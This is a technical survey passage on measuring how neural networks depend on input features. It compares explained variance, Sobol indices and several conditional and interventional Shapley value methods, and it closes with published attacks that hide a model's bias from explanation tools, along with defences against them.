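When data are ample, Jin, Zhu and Fletcher compute the score directly from the test data. A simple way to do this is to sort the images by feature value, split them into groups of equal size, and divide the variance of the groups' average outputs by the total variance of the output. All the images are real, so this method doesn't require estimating the manifold. The feature doesn't need a gradient either, so it can be a volume from segmentation software, or a category such as the make of scanner, which feature collapse can't handle.

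If there are too few groups, each is so wide that the feature still varies within it, and the effect of that variation counts as unexplained. For example, if the output is linear in a uniformly distributed feature and depends on nothing else, the true score is 1, but $B$ equal groups give $1-1/B^2$, which is 0.75 for two groups and 0.96 for five.

If the groups are too small, their averages differ by chance. A feature unrelated to the output has an expected score of $(B-1)/(n-1)$ when $n$ images are split into $B$ groups. With 185 images, the size of one test fold in the hippocampus collapse experiment, the expected score is 0.02 for five groups and 0.20 for 37 groups. Shuffling the feature values among the images and recomputing the score many times shows what scores chance alone produces for a particular dataset.

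### Generating images with a chosen feature value

A small dataset may contain only a handful of scans with nearly the same hippocampal volume. For this case, Jin, Zhu and Fletcher use constrained sampling, in which a diffusion model generates images that have a given feature value. A diffusion model ordinarily follows the gradient of the log density of noisy images. By Bayes' rule, restricting the images to those with feature value $v$ adds one term:

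$$\nabla_x\ln p_\sigma(x\mid v)=\nabla_x\ln p_\sigma(x)+\nabla_x\ln p_\sigma(v\mid x).$$

The added term is hard to compute because $x$ is still noisy, while $v$ describes the finished image. A common approximation denoises $x$ in a single step to get an estimate $\hat x$ and replaces the term with the gradient of $-(f(\hat x)-v)^2/2\tau^2$. Each step then also pulls the image towards the required value, more strongly when the tolerance $\tau$ is small. This approximation again requires a differentiable feature.

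To estimate the score, one can draw a value $v$ from the dataset, generate two images $x$ and $x'$ independently with that value, and repeat this for many values. The covariance between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ equals the explained variance, because the two images share only the feature value. This avoids the inflation that comes from averaging small groups. The pairs used for the causal concept effect instead differ in the target feature and should match in everything else.

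The generated images must also be as varied as real ones. Suppose a feature explains half of the variance, but the output's variance across the images generated at each value is only half what it should be. The score then rises from 0.5 to $0.5/(0.5+0.25)$, or 0.67. A user can detect this by comparing the output's total variance on generated and real images. The problem is more likely when data is scarce, because the diffusion model has to learn from the same data.

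Jin, Zhu and Fletcher demonstrate the method on synthetic images, for which the correct score is known, and on brain scans from OASIS-3. The synthetic images are the better test of the estimators because nobody knows the correct score for a network applied to brain scans.

### Sobol indices

For a single input column $x_i$, the score is the same as the first-order Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output. The total Sobol index instead measures the variance that remains when every other column is known:

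$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g\mid x_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(g)},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(g\mid x_{-i})]}{\operatorname{Var}(g)} .$$

When the columns are independent, the variance of the output splits into one part for each column and one for each combination of columns:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}V_{ij}+\dots$$

The first-order index counts only $V_i$, while the total index also counts every combination that includes column $i$. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* illustrates the difference with a standard test function,

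$$g=\bigl(1+0.1\,x_3^4\bigr)\sin x_1+7\sin^2 x_2 ,$$

where each input is evenly distributed between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The third input only changes how strongly $\sin x_1$ counts. Since $\sin x_1$ is positive as often as negative, knowing $x_3$ alone doesn't help to predict the output. Its first-order index is 0, but its total index is 0.24. For $x_1$ the indices are 0.31 and 0.56, and for $x_2$ both are 0.44.

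The total indices add up to 1.24. Their sum is called the mean dimension, and it is the average number of columns in a combination, weighted by the variance each combination contributes. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* trained a small network on 48,000 examples of this function and estimated the network's mean dimension at 1.241, so the estimator works well when the inputs are independent.

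A feature can therefore explain none of the variance even though the network uses it. For instance, the output of a network that detects disease might rise with brightness in one kind of scan and fall with it in another. The average output could then be the same at every brightness.

Explained variance can be computed for any feature of an image, such as hippocampal volume, because one can always select images with a given value of that feature. The total index is harder to extend because it requires holding the other features fixed, and fixing every pixel also fixes the volume. The user again has to supply a list of other features to hold fixed.

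*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* masks regions of an image and computes Sobol indices for those regions rather than for named features. The decomposition is valid even though neighbouring regions of a photograph are correlated, because a researcher can choose the mask for each region independently. But a partly masked photograph is generally off-manifold, and the scores show which regions matter without showing which properties of the image matter.

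### Correlated features

The two kinds of index can score features very differently when the features are correlated. Suppose the network's output is $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again the Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.8. The average of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$, which has a variance of 0.64, so $x_2$ explains 64% of the output's variance even though the network doesn't use it. The total index of $x_2$ is 0, because the output is fully determined once $x_1$ is known. For $x_1$, the explained share is 1, but the total index is 0.36, the variance of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is known.

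| Measure | $x_1$, used | $x_2$, unused | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 0.64 | How well does this feature alone predict the output? |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 | How much of the output's variance is left when the other feature is known? |
| Total index, feature redrawn independently | 1 | 0 | How much does the output change when only this feature changes? |

The last two rows are the conditional and interventional versions of $\tau_i^2$, divided by the output's variance. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional version falls to zero for both features, so a low total index can mean either that the network doesn't use a feature or that another feature duplicates it.

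*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a Sobol index as the share of the output's variance "caused by" a set of inputs. This is accurate when the inputs are independent, but in the Gaussian pair $x_2$ explains 64% of the output's variance without causing any of it.

The scores also depend on which output the user chooses. If the network outputs only the sign of $x_1$, the unused feature explains $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.8^2) \approx 0.44$ of the variance. Users comparing networks therefore have to use the same kind of output for all of them, such as probabilities or final answers.

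### Disentangled Feature Importance

In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) object to measures that treat shared information as redundant. Two common methods do this. One refits the model without a column and records how much the error grows. The other keeps the model, replaces the column with values drawn from its distribution given the other columns, and takes half the increase in error. Du and colleagues prove that, for squared error, both methods estimate the total index before it is divided by the output's variance.

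They illustrate the objection with two sensors that measure the same signal. If the signal has a variance of 1 and each sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, either sensor alone explains 0.99 of the signal's variance, but adding the second explains only another 0.005. One sensor is therefore enough for someone deciding which to buy, but someone preparing for a breakdown needs to know that both carry the signal, because if one fails, the other becomes essential.

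Their alternative has three steps. It maps the correlated columns to independent coordinates $z_j$, measures the importance $\phi_{z_j}$ of each coordinate by its unnormalised total index, and shares this importance among the original columns according to how strongly each column varies with each coordinate. For a linear map, the last step is

$$\phi_{x_l}=\sum_j \phi_{z_j}\left(\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial z_j}\right)^2 .$$

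Many sets of independent coordinates are possible. Du and colleagues choose the mapping with optimal transport, which moves the data points as little as possible on average. They add a small amount of randomness so that the method also works for categories. Without the randomness, the coordinates for the Gaussian pair satisfy

$$x_1=0.894z_1+0.447z_2,\qquad x_2=0.447z_1+0.894z_2 .$$

If the output is $x_1$, the coordinates have importances of $0.894^2=0.8$ and $0.447^2=0.2$. Converting these back to the original features gives a score of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ for $x_1$, which the output depends on, and $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$ for the unused feature. These scores add up to the output's total variance, whereas the explained shares of 1 and 0.64 double-count the variance common to both features.

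This sum is convenient, but 0.32 doesn't measure how much the network uses the column. Du and colleagues deliberately give positive scores to columns that are predictive only because they correlate with other columns. They guarantee a score of zero only for a column that is both irrelevant to the prediction and independent of the other columns.

The division also depends on the coordinates. With $x_2=z_1$ and $x_1=0.8z_1+0.6z_2$, the same formula gives the used feature 0.54 and the unused one 0.64, which reverses their order. Du and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of choosing the mapping define different measures. In their example with two identical columns, they take the shared value as one coordinate and credit each column with the whole variance, although their Gaussian formula would credit each with half.

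The simulations used ten columns of data, with a correlation of 0.8 between the first two, and an outcome equal to five times the first column plus noise. The predictable variance is 25, of which the formula assigns 17 to the first column and 8 to the second. Averaged over 100 simulations of 2,000 samples, the estimates for the first column were at least 16, and the method also identified the second as informative. Scoring the first column by refitting the model without it gave a much lower value. The method was also faster than the Shapley approximation used for comparison, because it doesn't refit the model for different sets of columns.

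They then applied it to 611 HIV samples with 832 features, to find which features of the virus's outer envelope predict resistance to an antibody. Thirty features were statistically significant. The three highest-scoring groups included both the sites where the antibody binds and other sites that vary with them. Including both is useful for prediction, but the score can't be used to tell whether a model uses the other sites or only benefits from their correlation with the binding sites.

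Du and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is high-dimensional data, where the mapping is hard to estimate. For a brain scan, one would therefore apply the method to a few measured features instead of the voxels.

### Testing many concepts in a layer

Researchers looking for shortcuts, such as a classifier recognising the scanner instead of the disease, may have dozens of candidate concepts. Testing them one at a time tends to flag every concept that is correlated with one the network uses. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead tests them jointly. For each layer, it estimates how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains given all the other concepts and the outcome, and how much none of the concepts explains.

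Including the outcome corrects a common false positive, in which a concept appears to explain a layer's variance only because it is correlated with the outcome. Suppose half of the scans show disease, and the make of scanner agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of them, so the two have a correlation of 0.8. If a layer encodes only the diagnosis, the make of scanner explains 64% of the layer's variance when tested alone, but no additional variance once the diagnosis is included. Including the other concepts likewise corrects false positives caused by correlations between concepts.

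Rane and colleagues report that their method recovered concept importance in simulated data more accurately than seven existing methods. They also inserted artefacts into images for skin-cancer classifiers, and their method detected the resulting shortcuts where the comparison methods gave false positives. For two brain-imaging networks, they checked the explanations by retraining the networks and testing them on out-of-distribution data. These checks are useful because a correlation in the original data may not hold in new data.

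Joint testing can also miss a real shortcut. If a layer encodes only the scanner, the scanner explains 36% of the variance beyond what the diagnosis explains when the two agree in 90% of scans, but only 4% when they agree in 99%. A shortcut that works almost perfectly is therefore among the hardest to detect this way. Joint testing can miss two near-duplicate concepts for the same reason, so it is worth testing them as a group as well.

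The result also depends on the list of concepts. If the list leaves out the concept that a layer encodes, a correlated concept on the list can appear to explain the variance instead. A large share of unexplained variance suggests that something may be missing, but it doesn't identify what. A concept may also explain much of a layer's variance even if later layers don't use it, so the result has to be checked against the network's output.

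### Explained variance compared with feature collapse

Feature collapse can give the same network a score of 0.33 or 1, depending on the baseline value. Explained variance needs no baseline, but it depends on how much the feature varies in the test data. Suppose a network's output is $a+t$, where $a$ and $t$ are independent features with a variance of 1 each, so each explains half of the output's variance. In a clinic where the variance of $a$ among patients is only 0.25 and that of $t$ is still 1, $a$ explains a fifth of the output's variance. Comparing two networks therefore requires testing both on the same population.

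A rare feature can also have a low score even when its effect is large. If a metal implant appears in 1% of scans and raises the output by 0.5, it contributes $0.01\times0.99\times0.5^2$, or about 0.0025, to the variance. If the other influences are independent of the implant and contribute 0.09, the implant explains less than 3% of the total variance, although it may determine the diagnosis for every patient who has one.

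The more serious limitation is that explained variance is measured without intervening on any feature. In the Gaussian pair, a collapse that holds $x_1$ fixed shows that changing $x_2$ has no effect on the output, but $x_2$ still explains 64% of the output's variance. More test images would only make that estimate more precise. Sampling from a diffusion model wouldn't help, because an accurate model reproduces the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

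When $a$ and $b$ are always equal, explained variance also can't distinguish the three networks that answer with the sign of $a$, the sign of $b$ or the sign of $a+b$, because each feature explains all of the variance in every network's output.

A collapse can also detect a dependency that explained variance misses. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent, each is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and a network correctly answers "yes" when they have the same sign and "no" otherwise. Neither feature alone explains any of the variance, since the network answers "yes" half the time whatever the value of either one. But setting $a$ to 1 for every input while leaving $b$ unchanged reduces the network's accuracy from 1 to 0.5.

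## Shapley values computed on realistic inputs

A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain which entries in the application lowered the score. Shapley values can show this because they divide the network's output for a single application among its entries, so each feature here is one coordinate of the input. Explained variance describes the network's output over a whole dataset, so it can't explain an individual score. However, the usual way of calculating Shapley values runs the network on combinations of entries that no applicant could have.

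### Dividing one output among the columns

Let $x$ be a row with $n$ columns and $S$ a set of columns. The value function $v(S)$ is the expected output of the network when only the entries in $S$ are known. If no entries are known, this is the average output. If all are known, it is $g(x)$, the network's output on $x$.

Now reveal the columns one at a time. Each new entry changes the expected output, and the Shapley value of column $i$ is the change it causes, averaged over all orders in which one could reveal the columns:

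$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to the difference between $g(x)$ and the average output.

Lloyd Shapley devised this formula in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. He proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes the earnings gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. None of these conditions determines $v$, and Sarpong and Commey say that defining it is often the most consequential choice in the method. Under the third condition, a column that never changes $v$ gets zero, but whether a column that the network ignores also gets zero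 depends on the definition of $v$.

### Filling the gaps from unrelated rows

The usual choice is the interventional value function, which takes the unknown entries from random rows of the dataset:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[g(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown columns and $x'$ is a random row. Splicing two rows together can produce an impossible one. In a table of abalone with four weights and three lengths for each animal, such a splice can give an animal a shell heavier than its whole body. For two standard normal columns with a correlation of 0.8, real rows with $x_1=2$ have an average $x_2$ of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of $x_2$ from a random row is more than three of these standard deviations away 42% of the time.

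Frye and colleagues tested whether splices lead to wrong explanations on artificial data where the correct explanation is known. Each row has 20 columns, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five columns contain noisy readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector built from random trees, classified every row correctly, so the five largest Shapley values for an outlier should belong to the first five columns. With splices, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. Conditional Shapley values, which fill the gaps with entries that fit the known ones, failed far less often.

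The errors arise because about half of the random rows have the other hidden value. Splicing one of them into a normal row mixes 0s with 1s, so the forest flags an outlier that the calculation created. This is good evidence against splicing, but it doesn't show that conditional values are reliable in practice, because the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and didn't have to estimate it.

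Splices can also distort a summary over the whole dataset. Frye and colleagues average each column's Shapley value for the correct label and interpret the result as the column's share of the accuracy. They give an example with disease severity, treatment intensity and death in which treatment gets a negative share. The reason is easy to see with specific numbers. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, 90% of these and 10% of the others get intensive treatment, and the risk of death is

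$$0.2+0.6\times\text{severe}-0.1\times\text{intensive}.$$

For a network that outputs this risk, the spliced share of a column is twice its coefficient times its covariance with death. Treatment has a negative coefficient, but its covariance with death is positive (0.095) because the patients who get it are sicker. Its spliced share is therefore $2\times(-0.1)\times0.095=-0.019$, which suggests that the column makes the network less accurate, but its conditional share is 0.037. In a network that classified abalone by age with 78% accuracy, one column also had a large negative share with splices, while the conditional shares stayed positive.

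### Two ways to estimate conditional values

The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Averaging over matching rows usually can't estimate it, because a dataset may contain no other row with the same age, income and debt. Frye and colleagues offer two solutions.

The first is a generative model that samples the unknown entries given the known ones. It is a variational autoencoder with a second encoder that sees only the entries in $S$, with $-1$ in place of the others. Training minimises

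$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\ln p(x\mid z)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the ordinary encoder, $r$ the second encoder, $p(x\mid z)$ the decoder and $p(z)$ the prior. The middle term trains the second encoder to predict, from the known entries alone, which codes the ordinary encoder would give the whole row. To estimate $v(S)$, one draws codes from $r$, decodes them, runs the network on the results and averages.

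The other solution learns $v$ directly. A second network $h$ receives only the entries in $S$ and learns to predict the first network's output for the whole row, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(X)-h(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

over random rows and random sets. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so a perfectly trained $h(x_S)$ equals $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. This requires the original network's outputs only on real rows.

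The same squared error measures how good any estimate of $v$ is. It can't reach zero, because the known entries don't fully determine the output.

| Dataset | Splices | Generative model | Learned directly | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
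| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The drug data has ten yes-or-no columns, few enough to find matching rows and calculate the conditional averages directly. Compared with splicing, the generative model removed half of the avoidable error, while direct learning removed 97%. Direct learning also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original network for the same precision. However, it requires training $h$ again for every network. A single generative model works for all networks that use the same data, and a user can check whether the rows it generates look realistic.

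### What conditioning costs

As Rozenfeld's formula showed, conditional values can credit a column that the network never uses. For the network that outputs $x_1$, the unused $x_2$ got 0.4 at the input $(1,1)$ when the two columns had a correlation of 0.8. The credit arises because the value functions differ when $x_2$ alone is known:

| Known columns | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
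| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns can be revealed in either order. In the conditional version, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The unused $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets 0.4. In the interventional version, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

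More columns make this worse. If an input has ten columns that all equal 1, and every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.8, the only column the network uses gets a Shapley value of 0.16 and each of the nine unused columns gets 0.09.

Another experiment by Frye and colleagues shows what conditional values measure when a model is accurate. They trained a random forest to predict from the ten drug columns whether a person had taken LSD, and it reached 82.2% accuracy. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of columns and used the gains in accuracy to calculate Shapley values. These agreed with the original forest's conditional values. If a model outputs the exact probability of each label, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the probability of the label given the entries in $S$, which depends only on the data. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength, but it is a weakness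 for measuring feature dependency, because the values show which columns are informative whether or not the model uses them.

In the census experiment, fine-tuning reduced the interventional value for sex to zero, while accuracy stayed at about 85%. The fine-tuning penalised the change in output from switching the sex entry and leaving the other twelve alone. The interventional value measures the same kind of change, so a value near zero was to be expected. The conditional value remained similar, which correctly indicates that the predictions still differ between men and women. But the conditional value can't show whether the network reconstructs sex from the other columns or uses them for other information about income.

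The image experiment used a network that recognised black-and-white handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, and treated each pixel as a separate feature. The conditional values traced the pen strokes, while the interventional values were fainter and more scattered. This scatter arose because the interventional values came mainly from sets containing nearly all the pixels. With fewer known pixels, the network no longer recognised the spliced images as digits. The clear strokes in the conditional values may overstate what the network uses, because pixels in the same stroke predict each other. Conditional values can therefore highlight a whole stroke even if the network reads only part of it.

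### Discarding unrealistic splices

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They make splices as the interventional method does, but average only over those that fall in a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr].$$

The region $Z$ can be the set of inputs whose estimated probability density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that $Z$ contains, say, 99% of the data. It can also be the set of inputs labeled as real by a classifier trained to tell real rows from altered ones. In either case, one draws random splices and rejects those outside $Z$.

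We can calculate the result exactly for the pair of normal columns. The table gives the Shapley value of the unused $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ when $Z$ is the highest-density region containing a given share of the data.

| Value function | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted to 99.9% of the data | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Restricted to 99% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Restricted to 80% | 0.31 | 0.49 |
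| Conditional | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The compromise works fairly well at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.99 it hardly differs from conditioning, because $Z$ is so narrow that it contains only points where $x_1$ is close to $x_2$. When $Z$ is the 99% region and $x_2=1$ is known, 82% of the splices fall inside $Z$ at a correlation of 0.8 and 20% at 0.99. If the data lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space, as pictures of ellipses do, almost no splices fall inside $Z$. The definition requires $Z$ to have positive probability under the intervention, so one would first have to thicken the manifold.

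Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two networks differ by at most $\delta$ within $Z$, their restricted value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the networks differ elsewhere. They also prove that interventional and conditional values lack this guarantee. For conditional values, this matters less when outputs are bounded, because the proof relies on outputs that can grow without limit on the few real inputs outside $Z$. If the outputs are probabilities and $Z$ holds 99.9% of the data, changing the network outside $Z$ alters the conditional $v(S)$ by at most 0.001 on average.

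According to another theorem, no distribution with this guarantee is closer to the interventional one in total variation distance. The paper therefore calls the restricted version the best approximation, but many other distributions are equally close. For instance, moving all the probability of the rejected splices to a small part of $Z$ gives the same distance but a different average output.

The restricted values add up to $g(x)$ minus the average output within $Z$. An unused column is guaranteed a value of zero only if $Z$ is a box, with a separate range for each column. Correlated data don't fill a box, so the method lacks this guarantee in the cases it was designed for, as the table shows.

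The experiments compare how often each method ranks the wrong column first. In one, the output is $x_1$, and the unused column $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.85 with it. Interventional values ranked $x_2$ first for none of the 500 inputs, restricted values for 4% and conditional values for over 30%. The researchers then added $5x_2$ to the output outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional values ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the inputs, and restricted values for about 10%. With 100 to 500 columns, correlations of 0.9 and a similar change to the output, restricted values ranked the right column first for over 80% of inputs. Conditional values did so for fewer than half, and the share fell as the number of columns grew.

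They also used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a dataset on crime in American communities to build models that rely only on race for realistic inputs and on an artificial column for all others. Restricted values ranked race first for most inputs and never ranked the artificial column first. Interventional and conditional values ranked an artificial column first more often than race.

These tests favour the restricted method in two ways. The researchers changed each model's behaviour exactly at the boundary of the region $Z$ that the method then used, whereas a real user wouldn't know where behaviour changes. They also made the artificial columns correlate with race to expose the weakness of conditional values. The results show that the method works when $Z$ is right, but give little evidence of what happens otherwise.

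Taufiq and colleagues report that the method's main failure occurs when features are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, their restricted values were very similar to conditional values. In another test, points lay close to a sine curve, and the output was the horizontal coordinate, so the vertical coordinate was unused. When the region held 90% or 85% of the data, the restricted values for the vertical coordinate were closer to zero than the conditional values. When it held 80%, the restricted values were no longer centred on zero.

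### Which version people use

Standard software usually computes the spliced version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common packages use the interventional value function and that it has also become dominant in recent research. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, use this function by default.

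TreeSHAP has another mode, which weights the branches of each tree by how the training rows split between them. This is a poor substitute for conditioning, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as an empirical conditional expectation. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that this mode's values roughly followed the spliced values. They attribute the differences to the tendency of trees to split on the most predictive columns first.

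A conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection of the output onto functions of the known columns. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) instead recommends value functions that use oblique projections, which take the dependence between columns into account. If the output is $x_1$, such a projection can attribute the whole output to $x_1$ without making splices, because the output is already a function of that column alone. But if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the output is equally a function of $x_2$, and the data can't determine which column to credit.

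The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values using 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version made participants' decisions more accurate than no explanation did, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The study included a conditional version that sampled nearby rows, but excluded versions based on generative models because they were too slow for live fraud detection. The results don't show which version best describes a model, since an accurate description may still not help someone judge a transaction.

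### Computing cost

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every set of columns. With 20 columns there are 1,048,576 sets, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible for more than 20 columns. The usual remedy is to add the columns in random orders and average the resulting changes in $v$. This gives the right answer on average, and the error halves when the number of samples quadruples. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) lists two other remedies, limiting the size of the sets and exploiting the structure of a particular type of model.

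Conditional values take more computation because each $v(S)$ must itself be estimated. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, cite an earlier comparison in which training a separate regression for each feature set was quite consistently more accurate than training one model for all sets, as the direct method of Frye and colleagues does. Training a deep network for every set takes too long, so Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes example rows as part of its input and makes predictions for new rows without further training.

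Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN on eight normally distributed columns with 1,000 training rows, where the true Shapley values are known. Methods that assume normal data were the most accurate, but they did notably worse on data from a different distribution. TabPFN needs no such assumption, and it beat the generative methods when neighbouring columns had correlations of 0.5 or 0.9. Across all the experiments, including five real datasets, it was usually the best method, and otherwise it was only slightly worse than the best and ran in a fraction of the time. The method doesn't remove the exponential growth in the number of sets of columns, and the experiments used only tables small enough to go through every set.

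Sampling adds random error to the estimates, and users often can't tell how much. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that two packages with conditional estimators, shapr and xplainfi, don't provide confidence intervals with established coverage for their importances. A user can at least repeat the calculation with new samples and a refitted estimator to see whether the ranking of the columns changes.

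ExplainerPFN reduces computation the most, using a pretrained model to estimate feature importance without access to the model it explains. More accurate estimates wouldn't let it distinguish two networks that use different columns but give the same output on all the data it is given.

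## Dependence that appears only away from the data

An auditor who tests a bank's model on impossible loan applications may get answers the bank arranged in advance. Testing only on realistic applications prevents this, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if the applications changed.

### Models built to pass an audit

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) hid the bias of models from two popular explanation methods. LIME runs the model on many copies of a table row with random noise added, then fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, here using spliced rows. Both methods run the model mostly on rows that don't describe real people.

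The attack combines a biased model, a harmless model and a detector. To build the detector, the researchers altered real rows as LIME or SHAP does, then trained a random forest to tell the altered rows from the real ones. The combined model gives the biased model's answer when the detector classifies a row as real, and the harmless model's answer otherwise. The biased model used only race for criminal defendants and American communities, and only gender for German loan applicants. The harmless model used a column unrelated to race for the defendants and communities, and the size of repayments relative to income for the loan applicants.

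In the table, "misled" is the share of new rows for which race or gender no longer ranked as the most important column. "Same decision" is the share of new rows on which the combined model gave the same decision as the biased one.

| Data | LIME misled | Same decision | SHAP misled | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
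| Loan applicants | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME is nearly perfect. The attack on SHAP is less convincing because it changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions. A decision changes when the forest misclassifies a real row as a spliced one, so a better detector would change fewer decisions.

If an explanation method runs the model only on realistic rows, the detector cannot distinguish those rows from real data. The restricted Shapley values of Taufiq and colleagues apply this idea, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack. Generated images offer this protection only if the detector cannot distinguish them from real ones. A variational autoencoder blurs its reconstructions slightly, and a detector could learn to recognise the blur. If the network then behaved differently on reconstructions, comparing its outputs for each original image and its reconstruction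 would often reveal the difference.

### Choosing the gradient freely

The attack works because, as with the ellipse pictures, data determine a network's outputs only on the manifold. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that these outputs don't constrain the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient close to the target. If the gradient and the target are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the mean squared difference between them is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the manifold and $D$ is the dimension of the ambient space. For a ten-dimensional manifold of 32-by-32-pixel digits, this bound is about 0.01.

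Their loan example needs only a flat manifold. A bank scores applicants by $0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the gradient immediately reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and changes the score to

$$0.9\,\text{gender}+0.1\,\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{taxes}).$$

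The bracketed term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now $(0.9,\;400.1,\;-1000)$, which makes gender look irrelevant. Projecting either this gradient or the original one onto the plane where taxes equal 40% of income gives the same vector, about $(0.9,\;0.09,\;0.03)$, in which gender has the largest component.

For images, Anders and colleagues trained a copy of each network to match the original's outputs while making its explanations look like the number 42. The explanations reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 with the target (1 means identical), and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single altered network produced manipulated explanations under the plain gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. After projection onto an estimated tangent space, the explanations of the original and altered networks looked similar again.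 The researchers also trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected explanations, with much less success.

The protection depends on an accurate estimate of the tangent space. If the estimate includes directions in which real data do not vary, a manipulator can still choose the gradient in those directions. For small colour photographs, the researchers had to use an autoencoder because the nearest neighbours were too far apart. The procedure took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

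### A dependency that no realistic input reveals

The bank's extra term disguises the discrimination and also makes the score very sensitive to changes in the tax rate. If the rate rises to 41%, the bracket becomes −0.01 for an applicant whose rescaled income is 1, which lowers the score by 10 and outweighs everything else. The projection correctly exposed the discrimination, but it also removed all sign of this sensitivity.

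An even simpler example has two inputs, $x_1$, which is standard normal, and $x_2$, which is 0 in all the data. $x_2$ could be a background glow that the hospital's scanner never produces. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The network outputs the sign of $x_1+10x_2$, so its accuracy on this data is 1.

The manifold is the line $x_2=0$, and every on-manifold test shows no dependence on $x_2$. The gradient of the score $x_1+10x_2$ is $(1,10)$, but its projection onto the line is $(1,0)$. Since $x_2$ has the same value everywhere on the line, collapsing it changes nothing, and it explains none of the output's variance. Even the interventional Shapley value of $x_2$ is zero, because every replacement value drawn from the data is also 0.

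Suppose a new scanner adds 0.2 to $x_2$. The network then outputs the sign of $x_1+2$, which is correct only when $x_1$ is positive or below −2. Accuracy falls from 1 to $0.5+0.023$, or about 0.52.

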